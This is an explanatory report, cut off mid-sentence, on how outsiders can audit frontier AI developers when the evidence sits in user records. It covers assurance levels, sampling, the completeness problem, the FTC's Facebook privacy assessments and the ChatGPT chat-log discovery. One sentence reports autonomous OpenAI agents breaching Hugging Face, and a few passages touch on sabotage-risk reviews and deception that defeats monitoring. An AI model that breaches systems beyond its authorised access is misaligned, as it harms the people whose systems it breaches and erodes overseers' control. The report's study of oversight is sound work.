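# Auditing frontier AI developers without seeing who their users are

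## What an auditor has to check, and when user data matters

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the most capable level available. They make commitments about how they test a model before release, how they respond when someone uses it to plan a crime, and what they do with their customers' data. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public does not have.

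Some of that evidence concerns only the model, so a company can show it to an outsider without involving customers. Much of the rest consists of records about real people, including their conversations, the warnings their accounts triggered and the documents they submitted to prove their age. Privacy law, contracts with business customers and company policy restrict who may read these records. An auditor may therefore have to judge, without learning who the banned users are, whether a company keeps them out.

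Demand for outside checks rose in 2026. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) link calls for better oversight to a wave of lawsuits over chatbot-related harms and to incidents such as one in which autonomous OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presented them partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

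### Audits, evaluations and internal reviews

People use the word "audit" loosely. Goyal and colleagues apply it both to outside tests of whether a model discriminates or deceives and to checks on whether a company obeys the law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly and distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or organisation. It defines a frontier AI audit as doing both, with deep access to non-public information, and covering the whole company, including its security and decision-making.

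A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, define a third-party evaluation as an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety properties or security posture by an organisation other than its developer. Evaluators write their own prompts and study the model's responses, so they can usually work without any customer's data. They learn how the model behaves under test, but not whether anyone at the company reads the alert when a customer gets working attack code out of it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one component as a stand-in for the whole organisation. For instance, a company can relax a filter for some users after the evaluation, and a favourable result then no longer applies to the product those users have.

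Internal review has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as examining a company's governance, risk management and controls and reporting directly to the board. Its staff work inside the company's security perimeter and should, by design, have unrestricted access to internal information, so they could in principle read the conversations behind a ban. But outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it, particularly when they can't see the findings.

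Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of internal and outside auditing, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists but only internal staff see the most sensitive material. They cite the review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and directly inspected little of the underlying sensitive evidence. Much of the content of such a review therefore depends on the company's own statements, even though an outside organisation wrote it.

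### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. A higher level means that the audit supports more confidence and relies less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Typical engagement | What the auditor takes on trust | What can escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks on one system, through its external interface, with a small amount of internal information | The company's statements, largely at face value | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
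| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of model internals, internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware suppliers |
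| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independently selected teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware | Very little beyond the soundness of long-studied cryptography and of the verification design | Evasion techniques new even to well-resourced designers; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

The important difference is between the second level and the third, because auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they judge the upper two levels not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they hedge heavily, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above that.

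The scale was built mainly for models, training runs, computing power and governance, but it extends fairly naturally to user records. Suppose a company promises to suspend the accounts of users it catches planning violence. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the policy and a manager's signed statement that staff follow it. At AAL-2, she would read a sample of cases. At AAL-3, she would have standing access to the entire case log, and at AAL-4, she would also have technical evidence that nobody had altered it. A straightforward implementation would show outsiders more user records at each level, so the choice of level also affects privacy.

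### Identity, content and account records

How serious that exposure is depends on what kind of "user data" the auditor needs, and the phrase lumps together three different things.

*Identity* is anything that shows which person or organisation an account or conversation belongs to, such as a name, an email address, a payment card or a passport scan. *Conversation content* is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. *Account-level records* are the entries a company keeps about an account's history. They might show that a classifier (an automatic filter that sorts conversations) flagged the account on 3 March, that an employee reviewed the flag and suspended the account on 5 March, or that the holder had earlier passed an identity check. If the company replaces names with arbitrary numbers in these records, an auditor can count the entries, compare their dates and follow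 one account through the whole process without learning whose it is.

In practice, identifying information gets past the boundaries, mostly because people include it in their conversations, for example by pasting in CVs, medical letters and contracts. A de-identified record has had names and other direct identifiers removed. Re-identification means working out whose record it is from what remains in it or from other data. A chat in which the user mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job as the only physics teacher at the local school may still point to exactly one person, even though it contains no name. Business customers can also be identified by a snippet of code or an unreleased product name.

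Even records about process can contain personal data. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a study of how outsiders could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy, warns that access to logs or ticketing systems could expose such data. It lists ordinary remedies: redaction, masking, viewing documents only on the company's premises, and logging what the reviewer opens. These reduce the risk but take time and coordination. They can also deprive the auditor of evidence, because the detail that identifies a user sometimes also shows whether the company made the right decision.

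### Which commitments need user data

Much auditing needs no user data. The seven commitments below are examples of promises a developer might make, not quotations from any company's policy.

| Commitment | Record that would prove it | Identity, content or neither |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests a model's safeguards before release | Dated test results, the release approval, and a cryptographic fingerprint showing that the tested version is the one in use | Neither |
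| Staff review flagged misuse on time | Times of each flag and each decision in the case log | Neither for timeliness; content to judge whether the decision was right |
| Banned users stay out | Ban list, later sign-ups, and the matches between them on card, phone, device or document | Identity, or a trustworthy result from someone who compared identities |
| Minors get extra protection | Outcomes of age checks and the settings applied to each account | Neither for the settings; identity to test whether the stated ages are right; content to test whether the protection works |
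| Only verified users get restricted cyber tools | Approval files, identity checks and access logs | Identity; content as well, to see whether use matched the approved purpose |
| Customer data stays out of training | Records of where training data came from, opt-out settings and filter logs | Usually neither; content if the auditor searches the training data for particular customer text |
| Deletion happens on schedule | Deletion requests, deletion logs and an inventory of backups | Neither for the dates; content or identifiers to search for surviving copies |

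Several rows split according to whether the auditor asks if a procedure ran or if it worked. Gomez and colleagues similarly distinguish between how well a control is designed and how well it operates in practice. Timestamps can show that an employee closed a case within 24 hours, but a company under pressure could meet that deadline by dismissing every case. Somebody has to read the conversation to check whether the employee closed the case correctly.

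Bans are the clearest case where identity matters. A banned person who returns with a new email address looks like a new customer in the account log. Someone can detect the return only by comparing payment cards, phone numbers, devices or identity documents across accounts. The auditor needs to know whether this comparison took place, whether it covered every account, and how many matches it produced, but she doesn't need the card numbers themselves. Access to restricted cyber tools is harder to audit, because a log entry reading "identity verified" is only the company's claim. To test it, the auditor must look at some of the documents or get confirmation from whoever checked them. If an outside vendor ran the checks, she can ask the vendor how many it performed and compare that number with the company's.

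The deletion row conflicts with several of the others, because a company that erases conversations promptly also erases the evidence of how it handled them. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which incident logs kept too little of the conversation for a proper investigation, because the standard retention schedule had already purged key data. The suggested remedy was to keep flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. This would help the auditor but would also keep the most sensitive conversations in storage longer than the rest.

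An auditor can check some commitments using test accounts instead of real users' data. She can open accounts, request deletion, get one of them banned and try to sign up again. This tests the live system without putting any customer's privacy at risk. But it covers only the evasions she thought of, and a company that recognises the test accounts can treat them better than the rest. It also doesn't show how staff handled last year's real cases.

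### Four forms of delegated audit

When the evidence is in real users' records, a person or a system has to examine those records on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see them. "Delegated audit" is a working label for this arrangement. It has four basic forms, which differ mainly in who or what must still be trusted.

An auditor can write a query, such as "how many flagged cases waited longer than 24 hours?", and have the company run it on its own servers and return the number, so no outsider reads any records. The company can also add random noise to the answer so that it reveals almost nothing about any one person, a technique called differential privacy. However, the auditor has to trust that the company ran the query unaltered on all of its data.

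**A cleared intermediary reads the records.** The company admits this person under a confidentiality agreement, and they report their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean teams" that handle confidential files in company mergers, and Gomez and colleagues describe rooms where the reviewer's computer has no clipboard, external drive or screen capture. Some intermediaries are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are also intermediaries. The resources OpenAI listed for them, as quoted by ITPro, include model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, but the list doesn't name customers' conversations. A human reader can notice things that a fixed query would miss because no one thought to ask about them. However, at least one outsider sees the records,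 and the public has to trust that person's judgement and the terms on which the company admitted them.

**A public authority appoints or licenses the auditor.** This changes who picks the auditor and who can punish a bad one, but not necessarily what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit US public companies. Three US states have laid the groundwork for third-party audits of frontier models, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. In Congress, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would embed outside evaluators in the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who would license them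 and who would pay among the questions for the next Congress. Payment matters because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient with it. For AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from somewhere other than the audited company.

**An agreed program processes the records.** The auditor and the company choose the software in advance, and it releases only its result, so nobody reads the conversations. If it runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it, the auditor can gain some assurance that the company did not swap in another program. Someone still has to decide whether the program measures the right thing, and the company still supplies the data.

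An audit can combine these forms. A licensed auditor might spend a week reading a small number of cases in person and then leave a program to check the rest. None of the four forms, on its own, guarantees that the records examined are all the records that exist.

### Sampling and the completeness problem

Nobody can read every conversation on a service with millions of users, so an auditor who looks at individual cases will look at a sample. Sampling also exposes fewer people's records, a few thousand instead of everyone's. Even a small sample can be statistically informative.

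Suppose a company promises to review every flagged conversation within 24 hours but fails in 0.1% of cases. The chance that *n* records drawn at random are all free of failures is 0.999ⁿ, which drops just below 5% when *n* reaches 2,995. So if an auditor draws about 3,000 records at random and finds no failures, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. As a shortcut, statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of records checked, provided none shows a failure.

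The size of the full log hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 records support the same statement about one million cases as about 100 million. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. How useful such a limit is depends on the harm. In a log of ten million flagged conversations, a failure rate just under 0.1% would still allow nearly 10,000 failures. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million records with no failures, and sampling no longer protects privacy for harms that rare.

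The auditor must also be able to recognise a failure when she sees one. She can easily spot a missed deadline from two timestamps, but a wrong decision about a conversation is much harder to spot, particularly after redaction has removed the names, places and dates. If redaction causes her to miss half of the failures, the same 3,000 apparently clean records can only support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate.

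All of this assumes a random sample of records. If 5,000 of one million flagged cases (0.5%) went wrong, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 failures on average, and the chance of its containing none is roughly three in ten million. But if the company picks the 3,000, it can take them all from the 995,000 clean cases, and the auditor would then find no failures. Her result would look exactly like that of a random sample from a nearly perfect log, and she could not distinguish the two by applying any formula to the sample.

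To stop the company from choosing the sample, the auditor can pick the records herself, using random numbers the company cannot predict, from a list the company has already fixed. But the company can still leave records off that list. If it removes the 5,000 bad cases before handing the list over, even a properly random draw from the remaining 995,000 finds no failures, because the list contains none, and the auditor badly underestimates the company's failure rate.

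Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming, with high assurance, that nothing material has been left out. They are mainly concerned with hidden training runs and undisclosed systems, but user records can also be incomplete, even when the developer is honest. Conversations that the classifier failed to flag never enter the log of flagged cases, so a perfect score on that log doesn't measure the misuse the developer missed. To estimate that, the auditor would have to sample from all conversations, which is far more intrusive. Developers also delete old cases under their retention schedules. Some business customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing, so there may be no content to sample for those customers.

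Interviews also give auditors only a sample, and the company may choose it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports the terms that Apollo Research published for its work at OpenAI. Under those terms, OpenAI selects the employees whom the assessors may question, and it can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, and the article is hostile in tone, but it takes these terms from Apollo's own announcement. Some of the grounds for withholding may well be legitimate. Even so, the assessors cannot infer from employees chosen by the company what the others would have told them.

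Most checks on completeness compare the company's records with a second source that the company would have trouble altering to match. Case numbers should run without gaps. The number of conversations in the archive should match billing totals, and the number of identity checks should match the vendor's invoices. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues add random sampling of logs, protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers, and compute accounting, which checks whether the company's declared activity accounts for all of its computing power. None of these checks is conclusive. A missing case number shows that a record is gone but not what it contained, and a bounty works only if an insider knows about the omission and is willing to report it.

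Goyal and colleagues tested a related trick, in which the audited company substitutes one piece of evidence for another. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor was also a neural network, and access to the classifier's internal layers was decisive in detecting the substitution. In a separate test, which measured how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access did. Small classifiers are very different from a company's case files, so the result is suggestive at most. It is still consistent with the sampling arithmetic, since more records make an estimate from genuine evidence more precise but are a poor substitute for access when the company may have tampered with the evidence.

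If a company refuses that access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards already allow. In a dispute over user records, it is hard to judge whether a justification is adequate, because privacy is often a good reason to refuse, and a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

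## Facebook's privacy assessments under US government orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has relied since 2012 on private firms to check how Facebook handles its users' data, a job similar to auditing a frontier AI developer. Facebook hires and pays these firms. The first, the accounting firm PwC, approved Facebook's privacy controls for a two-year period in which the company's executives learned that a political consultancy had misappropriated user data. In 2019 the FTC changed the terms of the assessments, and the next firm reported weaknesses. The public record of both firms' assessments is unusually full, although long passages of the released documents are blacked out.

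### The 2012 order

In 2011 the FTC brought an eight-count complaint against Facebook over its privacy promises. According to a later summary of the charges in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, and had promised that outside apps would receive only the data they needed when those apps could reach nearly all of users' data. Facebook settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (July 27, 2012) required it to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and obtain outside assessments of it for twenty years.

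Facebook chose the assessor, and the FTC's associate director for enforcement had sole discretion to approve or reject the choice. The order has no clause about fees, but because Facebook had to "obtain" the assessments, it became the assessor's client. The first report covered 180 days and each later one covered two years. Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, but it kept the later ones and handed them over only on request.

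In each report, the assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls (the procedures and technical safeguards the company used to manage risks to users' data) and explain why they were adequate. It also had to certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection, an auditors' term for high but not absolute confidence. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits" and warned of penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation of the order. But the order didn't require the assessor to search for violations or list weaknesses.

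### What PwC concluded and what Facebook knew

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2018) covers February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017. PwC dated it April 12, 2017, and a redacted copy became public the following year, after the campaign group EPIC (2018) filed a freedom-of-information request. In PwC's opinion, Facebook's privacy controls had operated with sufficient effectiveness throughout the two years.

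In March 2018 news reports revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested Facebook data through a personality quiz to target voters. EPIC puts the number of affected users at 87 million. According to CBS News, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that the company's executives learned of the misappropriation in December 2015. That was ten months into PwC's assessment period and about 16 months before PwC dated its report. Facebook did not tell the affected users at the time, and it is unclear from PwC's report whether Facebook told PwC.

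Who was to blame depends on whether PwC knew about the incident. If it knew and still gave a clean opinion, its judgement was at fault. If Facebook kept the incident to itself, PwC lacked the most relevant fact of the period, and the 2012 order did not specifically require Facebook to disclose it to the assessor.

The FTC's investigation found more than one incident. Another commissioner, Wilson (2019), summarised the agency's July 2019 complaint as alleging that Facebook told users they could limit sharing to their friends without clearly disclosing that apps used by those friends would also receive the data. Chopra adds that Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access, but let existing developers keep it for at least another year, and some favoured ones well into 2018. He also cites internal documents about letting apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on advertising,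 and cutting off those that spent less. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

### How the assessment missed it

PwC gave its opinion on a statement that Facebook's management had written. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covers the two years to February 2015, PwC says it examined "Management's Assertion" that Facebook had an effective privacy programme, "based on Company-specific criteria". The 2017 opinion is similarly based on the programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", according to the full sentence quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*.

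In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its privacy programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC tested controls to see whether they operated, so it did not take Facebook's word for everything, but management had supplied both the description of the programme and the criteria for judging it. Suppose one control requires a privacy team to review each new product before launch. An assessor can check the review records for a sample of products and confirm that the team met every time. She will find no exceptions even if the team approved a harmful policy at every meeting, or if the worst practice was an old one that never came up for review.

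Several of the practices the FTC later challenged would have been hard to catch this way. When an app collected data about a user's friends, the system was working as Facebook had built it. The problems were what Facebook had told users about that system and its decisions to exempt certain developers. PwC could have questioned both, since the order also required it to explain how the controls met or exceeded the required protections. But testing whether listed controls operate does not, by itself, cover either problem. An audit of an AI developer could miss similar problems if it tested only the safeguards the developer chose to list.

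The assessment also excluded affiliates that Facebook operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. PwC explained this after FTC staff asked in June 2015 how it had covered the companies Facebook bought during the assessment period. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and Facebook forwarded it. When staff asked about acquisitions again in June 2017, PwC replied in a few sentences, confirming that Facebook's description matched the controls in PwC's report. PwC had offered in 2015 to speak to the FTC directly, but the agency learned what PwC had tested largely from Facebook's letters.

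The regulator noticed a gap in the assessor's scope and asked about it in two letters, but both times it was asking about acquisitions, not app developers. The gap over acquisitions does not explain the Cambridge Analytica failure, because that data left through Facebook's own platform.

The FTC eventually faulted the assessors' work. Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) quotes an October 31, 2019 letter in which the agency's chairman, Joe Simons, wrote that the FTC had "effectively removed" assessors, in this case and others, by declining to re-approve those who had been "insufficiently rigorous". The letter doesn't name PwC, which the newsletter identified from earlier documents. The FTC therefore had power over the assessor all along, but an agency can't easily use its approval power well when the reports are favourable and their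 flaws emerge only through the press.

### The terms of the 2019 order

On July 24, 2019, the US government filed a new settlement in federal court that included a $5 billion penalty. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) includes a replacement for the 2012 order. The replacement took effect in 2020, and its section on assessments is much longer than the 2012 order's.

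| Subject | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the assessor | Facebook selects; the FTC approves or refuses | Facebook selects; a board committee of independent directors must approve, and the FTC and the Justice Department each have a right of approval |
| Removal | No clause | Facebook needs a majority vote of the committee, subject to the FTC's approval power |
| Content of the report | Describe the controls, explain why they are adequate, certify that they work | Assess each part of the programme, identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence and explain why it is sufficient |
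| Management's assertions | No limit on reliance | No finding may rely primarily on them, and the assessor must sign a statement to that effect |
| Facebook's duties to the assessor | No specific duty of disclosure | Disclose all material facts and provide all relevant material, except where it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege |
| Reporting | First report to the FTC; later ones on request | Every report to the FTC within ten days; the assessor also meets the board committee at least quarterly, partly without management |

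The limit on relying "primarily" on management's assertions is the most direct response to the PwC episode. In a public fact sheet, the FTC said the assessor must "look under the hood". The assessor may still use management's statements as supporting evidence, but it must also name the documents, samples and interviews behind its findings, so the FTC can see where it relied on the company.

The assessor's reporting to the FTC became only partly direct. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* that the assessor would submit its assessments to the FTC, but the order gives that task to Facebook. The FTC can demand documents directly from the assessor in writing. The assessor has ten days to produce them and may not refuse on grounds of confidentiality, trade secrets or legal privilege.

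A separate clause closely fits the events of December 2015. Facebook must report an incident to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside party, such as an app developer, has probably obtained or used the data of 500 or more people in breach of its rules. Had this clause applied in 2015, PwC should have learned about Cambridge Analytica more than a year before it signed its opinion. But the duty begins only once Facebook confirms the misuse, so a company can avoid it by not investigating.

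Chopra voted against the settlement. He argued that it let Facebook decide how much data to collect, as long as it created a paper trail. He also doubted that for-profit assessors have the right incentives when the companies they monitor pay them, an objection that critics now raise about assessors at AI companies. He questioned whether Facebook had given the FTC all the relevant documents during the agency's investigation, and said the company resisted producing Zuckerberg's files. An assessor with no subpoena power would presumably find it harder than the FTC did to get complete records.

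### The second assessor and the 2023 dispute

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order. It said it had not relied primarily on management's assertions, and its report identified "gaps and weaknesses" in the programme. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, writes in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the report covered six months and went to the FTC, the Justice Department and the board committee. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that Protiviti found significant gaps but also an "appropriately comprehensive" framework and new safeguards for facial recognition and for phone numbers that users had supplied for security.

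On May 3, 2023, the FTC ordered the company, by then called Meta, to show why the agency should not tighten the order again. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) attributes the action partly to the assessor's findings that Facebook had not complied with its privacy programme's requirements. The FTC alleged that the number and seriousness of the gaps in the programme posed "substantial risks to the public", but heavy redaction made it unclear what the gaps were, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023). According to another law firm, ZwillGen, the agency also alleged that Meta had misled parents about its Messenger Kids app, because coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with contacts their parents had not approved.

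The proposed remedies would have given the assessor far more power. According to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023), Meta would have had to pause all new or modified products until it satisfied an independent assessor that its privacy programme was sound. It would also have been barred from making money from the data of users under 18.

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the FTC's action "a political stunt". Meta objected that the FTC was relying on a report about the first six months of a twenty-year arrangement, and that Protiviti had described its findings as improvements to be expected in a new programme of that size. It said it had found, fixed and disclosed the coding errors itself, and that the FTC had no authority to rewrite a negotiated settlement on its own. In its formal response of April 1, 2024, Meta (2024)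 added that it had addressed all the assessor's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported the programme's design.

The dispute then turned to whether the FTC had the power to modify its order. The case timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), last updated on January 10, 2025, lists a Commission decision on that question. Whether Meta's privacy programme was adequate is a separate question, and the FTC's claims about the programme should be read as allegations. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same report, and the public can't judge the claims independently because the report's key passages are blacked out.

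### Would users' records have prevented the first failure?

PwC probably did not need to know who Facebook's users were to learn about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of their data. Facebook already knew about the misuse by December 2015, so PwC needed the company's internal file on the incident rather than access to anyone's account. The incident reports required under the 2019 order likewise must give the date, the causes, the types of data, the number of users affected and the steps taken in response, but no names.

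The same is largely true of the other practices that the FTC alleged. A list of developers with continuing access to friends' data would have revealed the exemptions. An assessor could have detected favouritism towards developers that spent heavily on advertising by comparing enforcement decisions with advertising revenue. She could have tested the privacy settings by opening two accounts, making them friends, restricting one and installing an app on the other to see what data the app received.

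Records of real users could have helped a little. A count of the profiles each app collected might have drawn attention to the quiz, and arbitrary numbers in place of names would have been enough to make that count. But the records would have shown an app using access that Facebook had granted, without revealing who the developer was collecting the profiles for.

Of the two more plausible causes, scope has stronger evidence than independence. PwC's reports show that it judged Facebook against Facebook's own criteria, and another firm with the same brief might well have reached the same opinion, whoever paid it. The evidence on independence is more circumstantial. PwC treated Facebook as its client and had a commercial reason to keep it, but none of the released documents shows that this softened a finding. Facebook also hired Protiviti, which reported gaps once the order required it to look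 for them. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the FTC changed the assessor's brief, Facebook's disclosure duties and the firm at about the same time, after a record penalty.

The Messenger Kids errors are a better argument for access to user records. Meta attributed them to a coding mistake, so there was no incident file to disclose until someone noticed it. An assessor could have looked for such mistakes by matching the participants in children's group chats against the contacts their parents had approved. She would have needed records from real accounts, but she could have used numbers instead of names and would not have had to read any messages.

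## Conversation records with names removed: the ChatGPT logs and Clio

An assessor could have done most of the Facebook checks using settings, dates and counts. To check what an AI model told people, a person or software has to read the conversations. There are two main ways to do this without names attached. Outsiders can receive the conversations after software removes direct identifiers, or the company's own software can read them and show people only summaries and counts.

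A copyright lawsuit has tested the first approach on a very large scale. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other news publishers and book authors brought similar claims, which a federal court in New York is handling together. The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs, wanted records of real conversations to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. Although they are OpenAI's opponents and not neutral auditors, they faced the same problem an auditor would, because only the company held the records.

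### How the two sides drew the sample

In a memorandum of December 10, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations for long-term storage, so only a few details, such as the date, can be searched. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the Times. The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

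In August 2025 the publishers picked nearly 20 million conversations from a list of conversation details that OpenAI had supplied months earlier. OpenAI had therefore fixed the list before the publishers chose from it, as sound sampling requires. But the list could include only consumer conversations that the company had kept, so it left out business customers' chats and anything already deleted.

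The sample had to be large because the behaviour is rare. The publishers and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. If a random sample of that size contained 200 relevant conversations, the 95% margin of error would be about 28 either way. A sample of 3,000, which was enough for the earlier example of missed review deadlines, would probably contain no relevant conversations.

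OpenAI then ran the conversations through software that removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. The company stressed that it had not designed this process to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, so confidential source code, trading strategies, medical details and financial information would stay in.

### The privacy arguments and the rulings

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample, and OpenAI refused. It offered instead to search the sample for keywords and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, hand over the matches, and use classifiers to describe the rest. Outsiders would have read less than 0.01% of the conversations, but they would have had to trust OpenAI to run the searches properly.

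OpenAI argued that its users had no part in the case and no chance to object. People ask ChatGPT about their immigration status or for help with an intimate letter to a partner, and a court order limiting who may read these conversations does not undo the first disclosure. The company also accused the court of a double standard, because the Times had so far successfully resisted handing over its own chats with OpenAI's models. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) cited a 2021 case about Noom, a weight-loss app, in which the judge refused to order an unfiltered handover of users' chats and required keyword searches instead.

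In her *Order* of November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why removing identifiers and the existing protective order, which restricts the use of evidence in the case, were not enough to protect users. She also pointed to a music publishers' case against Anthropic in which the court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample and that the court had therefore never weighed the users' privacy.

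Wang refused to reconsider in December. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and the protective order. She also held that the whole sample was relevant. Conversations that reproduce articles support the publishers' claims, and the rest may support OpenAI's fair use defence by showing what else people do with ChatGPT. An auditor would also want the unrelated conversations, to look for cases the search terms missed.

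District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker than in the case OpenAI had relied on, which concerned wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. Since he reviewed the orders only for clear error, another judge could still weigh the competing interests differently.

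The rulings gave the publishers and their experts, but not the public, access to the records under the protective order. Wang also directed OpenAI to give the same records to the book authors suing it.

### Why removing names is not enough

In an invented example, a user asks for help with a letter to her insurer. She mentions that she is the only vet on her island, that her practice burned down in February on a night when storms had stopped the ferry, and that she had let the alarm contract lapse. She has been taking antidepressants since the fire and asks whether the insurer could find out. The conversation contains no name, address or number for the software to remove.

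Suppose the country has 25,000 vets, of whom 40 work on islands. The fire narrows the 40 to one, and the local newspaper will have printed her name. Anyone who links her to the conversation also learns about the alarm contract and the antidepressants, which were not in the newspaper. Deleting the island, the profession and the fire would protect the vet better. But an auditor checking whether the model helps people mislead insurers needs the fire and the lapsed contract as evidence.

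In August 2006, as OpenAI reminded the court, the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her queries. The case doesn't show how many others could have been identified. A long conversation with a chatbot often contains more context than a list of searches. Language models can also do much of the reading and cross-checking that the reporters did, so a similar attempt today would presumably take less work and could cover many more people.

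The protective order reduces this risk by limiting who holds the records and what they may do with them, but it doesn't make the records anonymous. An audit that relied on de-identified conversations would also need enforceable rules against trying to identify anyone.

### Over-redaction, missing logs and the dispute over sanctions

OpenAI handed over the sample on December 15, 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions. This figure comes from the News Plaintiffs' (2026) July motion for sanctions, a partisan account but one that quotes the court transcripts. Wang calculated more than a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still blacked out some of their names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their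 articles.

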